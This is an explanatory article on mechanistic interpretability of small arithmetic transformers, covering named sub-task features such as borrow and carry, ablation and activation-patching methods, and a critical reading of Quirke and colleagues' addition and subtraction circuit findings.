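# Named features of arithmetic algorithms in transformers and how ablation tests them

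## What a hypothesised feature is and what an ablation shows

Mechanistic interpretability is the branch of AI research that tries to work out what computation a trained neural network carries out and what each of its parts contributes. A transformer, the kind of network behind current language models, can learn to add and subtract from examples alone. Arithmetic is convenient to study because every question has one correct answer and the hard cases, carries and borrows that run through several digits, are easy to list. A researcher can therefore write down a candidate algorithm, split it into named steps such as "borrow one" or "base difference", and look for the parts of the network that perform each step. The named steps are hypotheses, and researchers usually test them by ablation, which means replacing the output of the suspected part with something else and seeing which answers go wrong.

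In *Understanding Addition and Subtraction in Transformers*, Quirke, Neo and Barez (2024) trained 46 small transformers from scratch to add, subtract or do both. Their models are simple enough to illustrate hypothesised features and ablation, and their notation is compact.

### One subtraction inside a transformer

Take the line 325−129=+196. A token is the unit of text that a transformer takes in, and in these models every digit and every sign is a token of its own, so the line has twelve. Position P0 holds the first "3", P3 the minus sign, P7 the equals sign and P8 the plus sign of the answer. The digits of the first number are D2, D1 and D0 from left to right, those of the second D'2, D'1 and D'0, and those of the answer A2, A1 and A0. Digit 0 is always the units digit. (The trained models also pad the answer with a leading zero, left out here.)

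The model produces the answer one token at a time, from left to right. At the position of "=" it outputs the sign, at the position of the sign it outputs the 1, and so on. The schoolbook method works from right to left, starting with the units, where 5−9 needs a borrow. The tens column is then 2−2−1, which gives 9 and needs another borrow, and the hundreds column is 3−1−1 = 1. The model has to output that 1 before the other digits, although it depends on the units column. So something in the network has to bring information about the 5 and the 9 to the position of the plus sign before the model outputs any digit of the answer.

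The place where such information collects is the residual stream. The model first turns each token into a vector, a list of some hundreds of numbers in a small model, called the embedding. Each layer then adds its results to that vector:

vector at a position = embedding + outputs of the attention heads there + outputs of the MLP layers there

*A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits* (Elhage, Nanda and colleagues, 2021) describes this running sum as a communication channel, which does no processing itself but which all layers use to pass information to each other. After the last layer, the model multiplies the sum by a final matrix to get a score for every possible next token, and predicts the token with the highest score.

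Attention heads move information from one position to another. In the formulation of Elhage and colleagues, a head computes a value vector v_j = W_V x_j from the residual stream x_j at each position j. It mixes these into r_i = Σ_j A_ij v_j, where A_ij is the weight that position i places on position j, and adds the output h_i = W_O r_i to the stream at position i. The weights A_ij depend on the input. When a head at P8 puts most of its weight on P2 and P6, researchers say it "attends to" D0 and D'0. Such a head could use the 5 and the 9 to add a signal to the stream at P8 that this pair borrows.

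An MLP (multilayer perceptron) layer works on each position separately. It multiplies the position's vector by one matrix, applies a non-linear function to each result, and multiplies by a second matrix to return to the size of the stream. The numbers between the two matrices are the neurons. As *Is This the Subspace You Are Looking for?* (2023) points out, they can affect the model's output only through the second matrix.

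Heads, MLP layers and neurons are all components, but a model has far more neurons than heads or MLP layers. *How Much Do Circuits Tell Us?* (Li and Subramani, 2026) examines pretrained language models with between 234 and 1,188 heads and MLP layers, and between 229,376 and 350,208 neurons. The models of Quirke and colleagues mostly have two or three layers with three or four heads in each. Because a head can do different work at different positions, Quirke and colleagues make most of their claims about nodes. A node is one head or one MLP layer at one token position. For example, P9L0H1 is head 1 of layer 0 at position 9, counting from zero.

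### Two meanings of "feature"

In much of the literature, a feature is a direction in activation space, given by a vector v whose dot product with the network's internal state measures how strongly some property is present. Researchers commonly find features by training a second network to re-express the first network's activity through a small number of active units, then naming each unit after looking at which inputs activate it. Goodfire's *replicating circuit tracing for a simple mechanism* uses "features" in this sense for the learned units of cross-layer transcoders, networks that Goodfire trained on the language model GPT-2 Small.

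In work on arithmetic algorithms a feature is more often a sub-task, a quantity that a proposed algorithm needs. Its definition refers only to the digits of the question. Quirke and colleagues define the base difference of a digit pair as

MD_n = (D_n − D'_n) mod 10

and the borrow as

MB_n = 1 if D_n < D'_n, 0 if D_n > D'_n, and U (uncertain) if D_n = D'_n.

For 325−129, the units column has MD0 = 6 and MB0 = 1. The tens column has MD1 = 0 and MB1 = U, because 2−2 borrows only if the units column does. Anyone can compute these values without inspecting the network. The empirical claim is that some node in the network computes them too. From here on, "feature" means a sub-task, and "direction" means the other sense.

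*Is This the Subspace You Are Looking for?* describes directions that distinguish two prompts but lie in the nullspace of every later component, so nothing downstream responds to them. A direction that separates borrowing from non-borrowing questions may be of this kind, in which case it plays no part in the subtraction. A node can also compute a borrow without anybody having found the vector that encodes it. Quirke and colleagues assign sub-tasks to nodes and also report a direction along which their mixed models represent a borrow.

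The files that accompany these models use "feature" in the sub-task sense. Quirke's *QuantaMaths*, a collection on the model-sharing site Hugging Face, supplies four files per model. One holds the weights and another the training record. The third, behaviors.json, contains facts gathered by direct inspection, for instance that a node attends to D3 and D'3. The fourth, features.json, contains what the model cards call "hypothesized algorithm features", each tied to a node. In the cards' sample entry, node P12L0H1 implements A3.ST, where A3 is the answer digit and ST is a three-valued carry (no, yes, uncertain). ST belongs to addition, but the same entry appears word for word on the card of a model that only subtracts and the card of a model that does both, so it illustrates the format and isn't a finding about either model.

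It makes sense to keep the two files separate. A head's attention to D3 and D'3 is an observation, and it fits a sum, a difference, a carry or a borrow equally well. An entry in features.json is a claim about which of these the head computes. According to *quanta maths*, the code library behind the collection, the entries come from searches for sub-tasks such as "Make Carry", "Base Subtract" and "Borrow One". An entry therefore records that a node met the criteria set for that name, and is only as reliable as those criteria.

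### What a testable claim contains

The claim "this head handles borrowing" is too vague to test. A testable claim specifies a formula, a location, the damage expected from disturbing that location, and a control in which that damage should not appear.

The main text of Quirke and colleagues gives MB_n the three values above, but the glossary in their appendix defines "borrow one" as either true or false, and true when D_n − D'_n is below zero. For 2−2, the main text's definition gives "uncertain" and the glossary's gives "no". A node that fits one definition need not fit the other, and only pairs of equal digits can distinguish the two.

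A hypothesised feature's location is usually a node, but sometimes a group of nodes. Quirke and colleagues found sub-tasks that two heads share, and polysemantic nodes, which take part in more than one computation. Locating a feature at a node therefore rarely implies that the node does nothing else.

A prediction of what an ablation will damage should specify which questions the model will get wrong, which digits will be wrong and, if possible, what the wrong digits will be. For example, if P9L0H1 computes the borrow from the units column for use in the tens digit, ablating it should change the model's answer to 345−129 from 216 to 226. It should not affect the answer to 349−123, which is 226, because the units column does not borrow. If the model gets both questions wrong, or if the units digit also changes, the head does something other than computing this borrow, or something in addition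 to it.

Controls come in several kinds. Removing anything from a network tends to cost some accuracy, so Li and Subramani compare the named components with a random set of the same size and the same mix of heads and MLP layers:

necessity = (accuracy without the random set − accuracy without the named set) / accuracy of the intact model

They also test specificity by removing the components found for one task and measuring the damage to another. For whole heads and MLP layers, across six tasks including addition, removing a task's own components hurt it only 0.7 percentage points more than removing those found for other tasks when components were selected with one of their two methods, and 5.4 points more with the other. The components found for addition were therefore important for it, but largely because they were important for the other tasks too. Removing single neurons was far more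 specific.

A stricter control intervenes at the same location and changes only the activity substituted there. If a head encodes a borrow, replacing its output with its output from another question that also borrows should leave the answer unchanged. Quirke and colleagues used this type of control for carries. Swapping in activity from a question with the opposite carry changed the digit that depended on it, while swapping between questions with the same carry did not.

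### Four ways to replace an output

Let h(x) be the output of a component on question x, and let M(x; h ← z) be the model's answer to x when z replaces that output. *Optimal ablation for interpretability* (Li and Janson, 2024) describes the common methods in similar notation. Zero ablation uses z = 0. Mean ablation uses the average of h over many questions. Resample ablation uses h(x'), the component's output on another question x' drawn at random. Activation patching, also known as an interchange intervention, uses h(x*), where the researcher chooses x* to differ from x in a known respect. *How to use and interpret activation patching* (Heimersheim and Nanda, 2024) lists "resample ablation" as another name for patching, but the distinction between a random and a chosen source still matters because only a chosen source lets the researcher predict a particular new answer.

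An invented example shows how the methods differ. A head writes a bit b into the residual stream, with b = 1 if D0 < D'0 and b = 0 otherwise. A later layer counts any value of 0.5 or more as a borrow and outputs

A1 = (D1 − D'1 − borrow) mod 10

For 345−129, the head writes a borrow bit of 1, and the tens digit is 4−2−1 = 1. Forty-five of the 100 possible pairs of units digits require a borrow, so the bit averages 0.45 over random questions.

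| Method | Formula | Value used on 345−129 | Tens digit (correct: 1) | Wrong tens digits on random questions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Zero ablation | M(x; h ← 0) | 0 | 2 | 45% |
| Mean ablation | M(x; h ← average of h(x') over all x') | 0.45 | 2 | 45% |
| Resample ablation | M(x; h ← h(x')), x' random | 0 or 1 | 2 or 1 | 49.5% |
| Activation patching | M(x; h ← h(x*)), x* chosen | 0 from 349−123 | 2 | depends on x* |

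Zero ablation causes errors on exactly the questions that require a borrow. A researcher who tested only non-borrowing questions would see no errors and might conclude that the head is unused. The resampled bit differs from the true one with probability 2 × 0.45 × 0.55, which gives the 49.5%.

Small changes to the set-up change these figures, even with the same feature and head. If the head wrote 0 for a borrow and 1 for no borrow, zero ablation would break the other 55% of questions. If the later layer had its cut-off at 0.4, the mean value of 0.45 would count as a borrow on every question, and mean ablation would also give 55% errors. Li and Janson separate two effects that are combined here: deletion, which removes information about the question, and spoofing, which inserts false information. Spoofing makes the network treat the question as a different one, or gives it a combination of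 signals that never occurred in training. In the example, zero is the code for "no borrow", so zero ablation inserts false information whenever the digits require a borrow. Heimersheim and Nanda consider the mean slightly more principled, since zero has no special meaning for an activation, and the choice of value can change the measured importance of a component a good deal.

Patching yields the most informative result of the four. The source question 349−123 has the same hundreds and tens digits as 345−129, and its units column has the same base difference: 9−3 and 5−9 both give 6 modulo 10. The borrow is the only one of the proposed quantities that differs. Swapping in the head's output from 349−123 should therefore turn the tens digit from 1 into 2, and if it does, the head was carrying the borrow or something that varies with it. Had the head computed the base difference MD0, the swap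 would change nothing. A control comes from 341−128, whose units column also borrows but has a base difference of 3; that swap should leave the tens digit at 1. Zero ablation cannot separate the two names in this way, because it wipes out whatever the head was writing. (The framework of causal abstraction extends this style of prediction from one step to an entire algorithm.)

### Necessary and sufficient

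A component is necessary for a behaviour if the model fails without it. A set of components is sufficient if the model still works when ablation replaces the outputs of all other components. These properties are independent, not degrees of importance. With two heads, for example, either one can be sufficient without being necessary if the other can do the same job, or necessary without being sufficient if the behaviour requires both.

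If two heads write the same borrow bit, their outputs add up in the residual stream, so the later layer receives 2 when the units column borrows and 0 when it does not. The effect of ablating one head then depends on where that layer has its cut-off.

With a cut-off of 1, zeroing either head on 345−129 leaves a sum of 1, so the layer still registers a borrow and the tens digit stays correct. Each head is sufficient to deliver the borrow, given the rest of the network, but neither is necessary, and only zeroing both produces 226. With a cut-off of 2, a sum of 1 is too low, so zeroing either head loses the borrow. Each head is now necessary and neither is sufficient. The two heads write exactly the same thing in both networks, but ablating them one at a time would make them look useless in the first and indispensable in the second.

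Heimersheim and Nanda describe these wirings as OR and AND gates, and they show that the parts a researcher finds depend on the direction of the patch. Here 345−129 is the clean question and 349−123 is the corrupted one. Noising copies an output from the corrupted run into the clean run to find what breaks the clean answer. Denoising copies an output from the clean run into the corrupted run to find what restores it. With the cut-off at 1 (an OR gate), noising a single head has no effect, while denoising a single head brings the borrow back. With the cut-off at 2 (an AND gate), noising a single head removes the borrow, while denoising a single head has no effect. *Rethinking Circuit Completeness in Language Models* (2025) states the general result that noising cannot recover complete OR gates and denoising cannot recover complete AND gates.

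In arithmetic, the result also depends on which question is treated as the clean one, since both have correct answers. If the clean question is 349−123 and the cut-off is 1, both heads write 0. Replacing one head's output with the 1 it wrote on 345−129 makes the layer register a false borrow, so the model outputs 216 instead of 226. Changing that head alone can therefore cause a wrong answer, even though the head was dispensable under zero ablation. Calling a head "necessary" means only that it is necessary on the questions tested and under the replacement used.

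Heimersheim and Nanda use "sufficient" in a second sense, for an output that restores the clean answer when patched into a corrupted run. This is a weaker property than working when all other components are ablated. A late MLP layer will often pass the patching test because its output already reflects what every earlier head computed, but the layer could not produce the answer if those heads were ablated.

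OR-type redundancy occurs in trained networks. Quirke and colleagues found that no single node was necessary for delivering a carry to the answer, although the nodes of that class were necessary as a group, and other researchers have found backup heads that take over only when another head fails. Removing nodes one at a time can miss such groups. The keep-only test is more likely to reveal the omission, because the model will not work with only the mapped nodes if the map leaves out needed ones. In a five-digit addition model, Quirke and colleagues kept the 48 of 152 nodes that were on their map and replaced the outputs of the rest with averages. The model retained 0.94 of its original accuracy, against 0.00 for a random set of 48. When they used resampled values instead of averages, it retained 0.62. This is good evidence that the 48 nodes do most of the adding, but it is no evidence that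 their names are correct, since shuffling the labels among them would not change the accuracy.

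## One-layer addition: Base Add, Make Carry 1 and Make Sum 9

The addition features in the later work of Quirke and colleagues grew out of a study of a smaller network. In *Understanding Addition in Transformers*, Quirke and Barez (2023) trained a one-layer transformer with three attention heads to add two five-digit numbers, then tried to name what each head does. A line such as 54321+77779=132100 has 18 tokens. The first number fills positions P0 to P4, the second fills P6 to P10, the equals sign is at P11, and the answer digits A5 to A0 fill P12 to P17. Training covered fewer than two million of the ten billion possible questions, so the model cannot have memorised its answers.

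Quirke and Barez chose a model with three heads because its attention pattern was the easiest to read. Models with two, three or four heads all learned the task, but with two heads a single head attended to several digit pairs, and with four heads two of them had the same attention pattern. The division into one job per head is therefore partly a result of choosing the three-head model.

### Five names taken from the arithmetic

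Before assigning features to attention heads, Quirke and Barez listed what they thought any correct addition algorithm must do. Their list has three base features, each computed from one digit pair, and two compound features that link columns.

| Name | Definition |
|---|---|
| Base Add (BA) | BA_n = (D_n + D'_n) mod 10 |
| Make Carry 1 (MC1) | MC1_n = 1 if D_n + D'_n ≥ 10, otherwise 0 |
| Make Sum 9 (MS9) | MS9_n = 1 if D_n + D'_n = 9, otherwise 0 |
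| Use Carry 1 (UC1) | add MC1 from the column to the right to this column's sum |
| Use Sum 9 (US9) | pass a carry on to the left if this column sums to 9 and the column to its right makes a carry |

The later papers rename BA and MC1 as SA and SC, and fold the carry and the sum of 9 into one three-valued feature.

Not every addition algorithm needs Make Sum 9. The schoolbook method adds the incoming carry to a column first and then checks whether the total reaches 10, so it never has to check whether the digits sum to 9. Make Sum 9 becomes useful when an algorithm examines each column separately, before it knows the carry from the right. These subtasks are therefore one reasonable way to divide up addition, and whether this network divides it up the same way has to be tested.

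Most questions need only Base Add, fewer need a carry, and very few need Use Sum 9, so Quirke and Barez expected the model to learn the features in that order, separately for each digit. The loss curves largely matched this prediction. The units digit, which never receives a carry, improved first, and on digits 1 to 3 the questions without carries improved faster than those with them. This is decent evidence that the categories matter to how the model learns, but weak evidence about its mechanism, because almost any system that learns common, simple cases before rare, complicated ones would produce similar curves.

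### The proposed circuit for A3

From the equals sign onwards, each head attends to one digit pair at a time and moves one column to the right with each new token. The heads are one column apart, so together they cover three neighbouring columns at any position. The model predicts A3, the thousands digit, at P13. Quirke and Barez assign the work at that position as follows.

| Head | Digit pair | Claimed feature | Possible values |
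|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | D1, D'1 | MC1 | 2 |
| 2 | D2, D'2 | MC1 and MS9 | 3 (carry, sum of 9, neither) |
| 3 | D3, D'3 | BA | 10 |

The MLP layer is then supposed to combine the three results:

A3 = (BA_3 + MC1_2 + [1 if MS9_2 = 1 and MC1_1 = 1]) mod 10

For 12380+34650 = 047030, head 3 reads 2 and 4, which sum to 6. Head 2 reads 3 and 6, which sum to 9, and head 1 reads 8 and 5, which produce a carry. The carry passes through the 9, so the answer digit A3 is 7 instead of 6. The middle digits of longer sums follow the same rule, and the last two digits follow a shortened version of it. Quirke and Barez suspected that the model has a better method for A5 and A4 but did not work it out.

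Quirke and Barez describe the MLP more specifically than the formula does. They claim that it has memorised the correct digit for each of the 2 × 3 × 10 = 60 combinations the three heads can produce. They argue that the layer is large enough to do this, but say they have not proven the claim experimentally. Measuring accuracy could not prove it, because the formula uses heads 1 and 2 only to decide whether a carry comes in. A network that first reduced their six combinations to a single bit, and then added that bit to the base sum, would give the same answer in all 60 cases. To tell the two apart, a researcher would have to look at the MLP's neurons.

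The heads' names may also overstate what the heads compute. In a one-layer model, the heads read only the token and position embeddings. If a head gives fixed attention weights to D2 and D'2, its output has the form f(D2) + g(D'2), so changing D2 from 0 to 5 shifts the output by the same amount whatever D'2 is. A carry bit can't have this form, because the same change creates a carry when D'2 is 5 but not when D'2 is 0. The same argument rules out an output that encodes only Base Add. A head with fixed weights can therefore only pass on the two digits or something like their plain sum, and the MLP has to work out whether the sum reaches 10. All three heads may be sending the same kind of signal about different columns, in which case "Make Carry 1" describes a head together with what the MLP does with its output.

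### Removing positions

Quirke and Barez first ablated the residual stream at one token position at a time, replacing it with the mean according to the main text but with zero according to the appendix. They measured loss as the average negative log-likelihood of the correct answer digits, so lower is better. The loss was 0.070 when they ablated any one of P0 to P10 or P17. Ablating any one of P11 to P16 raised it to between 0.322 (P11) and 1.181 (P15). They concluded that the whole calculation takes place at these six positions.

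A second version used more than 100 hand-made questions and 64 random ones, and recorded which digits were wrong. Ablating P12 made only A4 wrong in 97 questions, ablating P13 made only A3 wrong in 85, and the pattern continued for the remaining digits. Each digit therefore depends on the position just before it.

Both results were guaranteed in a one-layer model. According to the appendix, the ablated vector is the residual stream after the layer. Nothing after that point moves information between positions, so the vector at P13 affects only the token predicted at P13, which is A3. The vectors at P0 to P10 predict parts of the question, which the loss doesn't count. If Quirke and Barez had ablated the stream before the layer, the heads would have had no access to the question's digits, and the loss could hardly have stayed at 0.070.

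They also remark that the model could have started on the carries at P7 to P11 but doesn't, and suggest that a compact algorithm may be easier to train. The architecture is enough to explain this for the positions before P11, because with only one layer, no later position can read what the heads and the MLP compute at P7 to P10. The position test is informative only in deeper models, where a later layer can read earlier results.

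### Removing heads

Ablating single heads tests the names. Quirke and Barez replaced each head's output with its mean and measured the loss on Base Add questions, in which no column needs a carry, such as 11111+22222. Removing head 1 or head 2 raised the average loss from 0.05 to 0.08, while removing head 3 raised it to 3.7. Guessing uniformly among ten digits would give a loss of 2.3, so without head 3 the model does worse than guessing, because it puts most of the probability on wrong digits. The appendix shows the same pattern but gives different figures for what appears to be the same experiment, 4.712 for the important head and 0.016 and 0.062 for the other two. It also numbers the important head 1, counting from zero.

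So the model needs head 3 to add digits when there are no carries, and it hardly needs the other heads. This fits the claim that head 3 handles Base Add, though the head may only be passing on the digits.

The small rise in loss is almost no evidence about what heads 1 and 2 do, because we would expect it whether or not they handle carries. If the MLP treats a carry head's average output as "no carry", removing that head has as little effect here as removing an idle one. A borrow head can look unused on questions that don't borrow for the same reason.

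A better test would use questions where the carry decides a digit. The hundreds column carries in 12600+34700 = 047300 but not in 12100+34200 = 046300, although its base sum is 3 in both. Copying head 2's output at P13 from the second question into the first should change A3 from 7 to 6 and leave every other digit unchanged. The hand-made set already contained questions with carries and with sums of 9, but the head-by-head losses Quirke and Barez publish are for Base Add questions.

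The paper does report that, over questions in general, removing head 3 does the most damage, removing head 2 does less, and removing head 1 does little. With random digits, the hundreds column makes a carry 45% of the time, while head 1 matters for A3 only if the hundreds column sums to 9 and the tens column carries, which happens 4.5% of the time. The ranking is therefore the expected one, but three heads would also fall into that order by chance one time in six.

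A second model provides somewhat better evidence. Quirke and Barez trained it from a different random seed, with a different optimiser and a plus sign at the start of the answer, then ablated its nodes one at a time on a set of questions enriched with carries. At the positions that predict A4 to A0, removing the head labelled Base Add made 54 to 72% of questions fail, compared with 15 to 27% for the Make Carry head and 9 to 15% for the Use Sum 9 head. These heads clearly matter when the questions contain carries, but the failure rates don't show whether the questions that failed were the ones that needed a carry. The automated search that assigned the labels left all six MLP nodes unnamed, although removing one of them made 39 to 75% of questions fail. Quirke and Barez list a proper ablation study of the MLP as future work.

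### The predicted failure, and a disagreement over 555+446

The rule for A3 uses three columns, so it misses a carry from the units that must pass through two columns that each sum to 9. Quirke and Barez predicted this weakness from their analysis and then found it. The model had low loss on 45+55=100, where the carry passes through one 9, and high loss on 445+555=1000, where it passes through two. They cite the noisy training curve for Use Sum 9 questions as support. In the table of final losses by question type, Use Sum 9 has the lowest loss, below 0.001, and Base Add has the highest, 0.021, but Quirke and Barez caution that these values are not very informative because the types occur at such different rates.

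The prediction could have failed, so its success counts as evidence, but only for the three-column window, which was already visible in the attention patterns. Any network that based A3 on those columns alone would fail on the same questions, whatever its heads computed.

The choice of features does affect a different digit. Quirke and Barez published their algorithm as pseudocode, which a reader can run by hand on 555+446, whose correct sum is 1001. The units make a carry (5+6 = 11), and the tens and hundreds both sum to 9.

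- Units: 11 mod 10 = 1.
- Tens: 9 plus the carry from the units gives 10, so the digit is 0.
- Hundreds: the tens column makes no carry of its own, but it sums to 9 and the units carry, so the rule adds 1. The digit is again 0.
- Thousands: the hundreds column sums to 9, but the tens column makes no carry of its own, so the rule adds nothing. The digit is 0 and should be 1.

The pseudocode therefore returns 0001. In their later paper, Quirke and colleagues say that the same one-layer model uses only Base Add and the simple carry, and that it answers this question with 0901.

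| | Thousands | Hundreds | Tens | Units |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Correct sum | 1 | 0 | 0 | 1 |
| BA, MC1 and MS9 (published pseudocode) | 0 | 0 | 0 | 1 |
| BA and MC1 only (later description) | 0 | 9 | 0 | 1 |

The two accounts are incompatible. Without Make Sum 9, the hundreds digit is 9, so 0901 follows from the later description. But that description omits a feature that the original study assigned to head 2, and a model with only the features it describes would also get 45+55 wrong, a case where the original study reported low loss.

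The model's overall accuracy suggests that the original version is correct. On random five-digit questions, the pseudocode fails only when a carry reaches two consecutive columns that each sum to 9. This has a probability of 0.45 × 0.1 × 0.1 = 0.45% for each of three possible starting columns, and no two cases can occur together, so the error rate is 1.35%. With only BA and MC1, a carry into a single such column causes an error, and the rate rises to about 17%. Quirke and colleagues report 99% accuracy for the one-layer model. If they measured that on random questions, the model must be doing something equivalent to Make Sum 9, and 0901 is probably a mistake in the summary. Running the original model on 555+446 and checking the hundreds digit would show whether this is right.

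### Similar names in multiplication

Qiu, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Explaining and Tuning Transformer-based LLMs in Arithmetic Tasks with Human Strategies*, adopted this framework for one-layer models that add, multiply or divide. Their addition model with three heads reached 99.9% on randomly sampled questions. If that figure counts whole answers, it is higher than the 98.65% that the pseudocode can reach, so the model would have to use more than three columns at least some of the time. Yet they too attribute its trouble with long carries to heads that cover only three digits.

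The subtasks for multiplying a five-digit number by a single digit are Base Multiply (BM), which is the product of one digit pair, Make Carry, Use Carry, and Use Carry and Further Carry (UCFC), in which a column receives a carry and sends another one on. UCFC replaces Use Sum 9. Make Carry and Use Carry keep their names from addition but cover different quantities, because a carry in addition is 0 or 1, while here it can be anything from 0 to 8 (9 × 9 = 81). A head that supplies the carry therefore has to distinguish nine cases.

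Qiu and colleagues improved on the 2023 ablation design. In a three-head model that writes its answer starting with the units digit, they replaced each head's output with its mean over the whole dataset, for three kinds of question instead of one. They don't define "CA", their label for the middle kind, but it presumably stands for questions that use a carry. The values are average losses.

| Head removed | BM questions | "CA" questions | UCFC questions |
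|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.000 | 0.001 | 0.002 |
| Head 0 | 0.315 | **7.846** | 0.784 |
| Head 1 | 0.632 | 0.979 | **6.161** |
| Head 2 | **5.552** | 1.258 | 1.116 |

Each kind of question depends most on a different head, which is evidence of specialisation that the test on Base Add questions could not provide. Qiu and colleagues conclude that every head has a well-defined role, and rate the remaining six losses as minor. But these losses aren't that small. A loss of 1.258 means that the correct digit typically gets a probability of about 28%, compared with close to 100% in the intact model.

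The bottom row is harder to explain. Qiu and colleagues write that Base Multiply underpins all the other tasks, since the model needs a product before it can apply a carry to it. If head 2 supplied the product, removing that head should greatly increase the loss on all three kinds of question. Instead, the loss is 5.552 on questions without carries and only 1.116 to 1.258 on the others. Perhaps other heads also supply the digits when a carry is involved, or perhaps the heads divide the work by type of question rather than by step of the algorithm. The model's wrong answers would help to decide between these explanations. If head 0 supplies the carry, removing it should change exactly the digits of 57257 × 2 that receive one, but an average loss doesn't show which digits changed.

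## Two-layer addition: three successive hypotheses about carrying

The one-layer model fails when a carry has to pass through two or more columns that each sum to 9, and Quirke and Barez found the same weakness in a second one-layer model trained from a different seed. Quirke and colleagues trained a one-layer model on more questions with such carries, which made it learn faster but did not lower its final loss. Adding heads did not help, nor did a longer question format that gave the model more positions to work in before its first answer digit. The smallest model that reduced the loss substantially had two layers with three heads each. The one-layer model got 12,621 five-digit questions wrong per million, and the two-layer model got none wrong. If the questions were random, the one-layer model's error rate of 1.26% is close to the 1.35% expected from the published pseudocode with Make Sum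 9, and far from the 17% expected without that feature.

The leading answer digit, A5, shows why a second layer helps. In 44445+55555=100000, A5 depends on a carry that starts in the units, and the model has to output it at P11, the position of the equals sign. In a one-layer model, the three heads at P11 can read only embeddings, but A5 depends on five digit pairs. A two-layer model can process some pairs at earlier positions, and its second-layer heads can then collect the results at P11.

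Quirke and colleagues made three attempts to describe what the model does at those earlier positions. They give all three in the appendices of an earlier version of their paper, which covers 21 models. The 2026 revision covers 46 models, adds new tests, and contradicts the earlier text on some points.

### Hypothesis 1: the one-layer features again

The attention pattern at the answer positions resembled that of the one-layer model, with heads moving one digit pair to the right at each new token. Quirke and colleagues call this pattern a staircase. They first assumed that the two-layer model computes the same features as the one-layer model, now under new names: SA for Base Add, SC for Make Carry 1 and SS for Make Sum 9. The early positions would then supply the information about sums of 9 that the one-layer model could not use. Under this hypothesis the thousands digit is

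A3 = (SA_3 + [SC_2 or (SS_2 and SC_1) or (SS_2 and SS_1 and SC_0)]) mod 10

This formula is correct for every question. The corresponding formula for A5 has five terms and needs nine values, SC for five columns and SS for four. Quirke and colleagues suspected that positions P8 to P11 had too few useful nodes for this, and they dropped the hypothesis without testing it. In the 2026 revision, they write that they discarded earlier accounts that did not survive their controls, but no control ruled out this one.

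The intuition is also open to doubt. In the one-layer account, a single head supplied both the carry and the sum of 9 for its column. In the two-layer model, five heads contribute to A5 from P8 to P11, one for each digit pair. If each head sent both values for its pair, five heads would be enough.

### Hypothesis 2: storing the whole digit sum

The next idea was that the model stores the plain sum of each pair, T_n = D_n + D'_n, which is a number from 0 to 18. Adding the carry from the right gives a running total for each column:

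R_0 = T_0

R_n = T_n + ⌊R_{n−1} / 10⌋

Each answer digit except the leading one is R_n mod 10, and the leading digit is the carry out of the leftmost column. For 555+448, the digit sums from left to right are 9, 9 and 13. The totals are R_0 = 13, R_1 = 9+1 = 10 and R_2 = 9+1 = 10. From right to left, these give the digits 3, 0 and 0 and a leading 1, so the answer is 1003.

Experiments by Quirke and colleagues contradicted this scheme, which they found elegant and compact. Under the scheme, the model would have the entire answer by P11, but it still computes the digit sums SA one column at a time from P11 to P16. They suggest that the model learns this column-by-column method early in training, because it is enough for simple questions, and that nothing later leads the model to replace it. At P11 the model needs only A5, and it can leave A4 until P12.

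The experiments therefore refute the schedule, but they provide little evidence about the storage format. A node at P8 could still write the full sum of its digit pair, from 0 to 18, and a later layer could extract what it needs. Quirke and colleagues tabulate how to get SA, SC and SS from that sum. As in the one-layer model, a head with fixed attention weights is also better suited to sending a sum than a carry. Any of the carry heads below might be sending such a sum.

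### Hypothesis 3: a carry with three values

The hypothesis that Quirke and colleagues kept sorts digit pairs into three classes. They call the sorting function TriCase and its result ST:

ST_n = 0 if D_n + D'_n ≤ 8

ST_n = 1 if D_n + D'_n ≥ 10

ST_n = U (uncertain) if D_n + D'_n = 9

A pair that sums to 9 passes on a carry only if it receives one. The units column never receives one, so there a sum of 9 counts as 0. (The formula printed in 2026 makes ST_0 equal to 0 for every units sum, even 5+8. This must be a slip, since the accompanying text says that ST_0 can be 0 or 1.)

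A second function, TriAdd, combines the value X of a column with the value Y of what lies to its right:

TriAdd(X, Y) = Y if X = U, otherwise X

Repeating this down to the units gives SV, the carry out of a column once the model has taken all the columns to its right into account:

SV_0 = ST_0

SV_1 = TriAdd(ST_1, ST_0)

SV_2 = TriAdd(TriAdd(ST_2, ST_1), ST_0)

Each answer digit is then A_n = (SA_n + SV_{n−1}) mod 10, except that the units digit is just SA_0 and the leading digit is the SV of the leftmost column. For 555+448=1003:

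| Column | Digits | SA | ST | SV | Answer digit |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Units | 5, 8 | 3 | 1 | 1 | A0 = 3 |
| Tens | 5, 4 | 9 | U | TriAdd(U, 1) = 1 | A1 = (9+1) mod 10 = 0 |
| Hundreds | 5, 4 | 9 | U | TriAdd(TriAdd(U, U), 1) = 1 | A2 = (9+1) mod 10 = 0 |
| Thousands | none | | | | A3 = SV_2 = 1 |

The calculation can run from left to right, in the order the model reads the question. The carry into the thousands is still uncertain after each 4 of 448, and the 8 determines it.

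The definition of TriAdd changed between versions. In the earlier version, a column that sums to 9 stays "uncertain" even when the column to its right definitely doesn't carry. The 2026 definition turns it into 0 in that case. In 505+405=910, for example, the hundreds sum to 9, the tens to 0 and the units to 10. Under the earlier definition, combining the hundreds with the tens first gives "uncertain", which the carry from the units then turns into a false carry, giving 1910. The earlier definition works only when the columns are combined from the units upwards, which is how the earlier pseudocode nests its calls. The 2026 definition works with either grouping, as a left-to-right algorithm requires.

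ST contains the same information as SC and SS together. It is 1 when SC is 1, U when SS is 1, and 0 when both are 0. SV_2 always equals the bracket in Hypothesis 1's formula for A3, and the running totals of Hypothesis 2 produce the same carries. All three hypotheses therefore give the right answer to every question, so we can't distinguish them by measuring the intact model's accuracy. They differ only in what the nodes store and when they compute it.

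### What the interchange experiments found

Quirke and colleagues arrived at Hypothesis 3 by repeatedly adjusting pseudocode to fit their results. For example, ablating head P10L0H1 damaged answer digits A5, A4, A3 and A2 but not A1 or A0, so in the pseudocode that head contributes only to the four damaged digits. The pseudocode's agreement with such results is therefore not independent evidence that it is correct.

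As a separate check, Quirke and colleagues used activation patching to test each head together with the MLP layer that follows it, and looked at which digits changed. The node positions below come from a five-digit addition model, although the original table's caption calls it a mixed model.

| Heads | Claimed feature | Result of patching |
|---|---|---|
| P8L0H1 | ST_2 | Depends on D2 and D'2; supplies a carry bit for A5 and A4 |
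| P9L0H1 | ST_1 | Depends on D1 and D'1; supplies a carry bit for A5, A4 and A3 |
| P10L0H1 | TriAdd(ST_1, ST_0) | Depends on D0 and D'0; supplies a carry bit for A5 to A2 |
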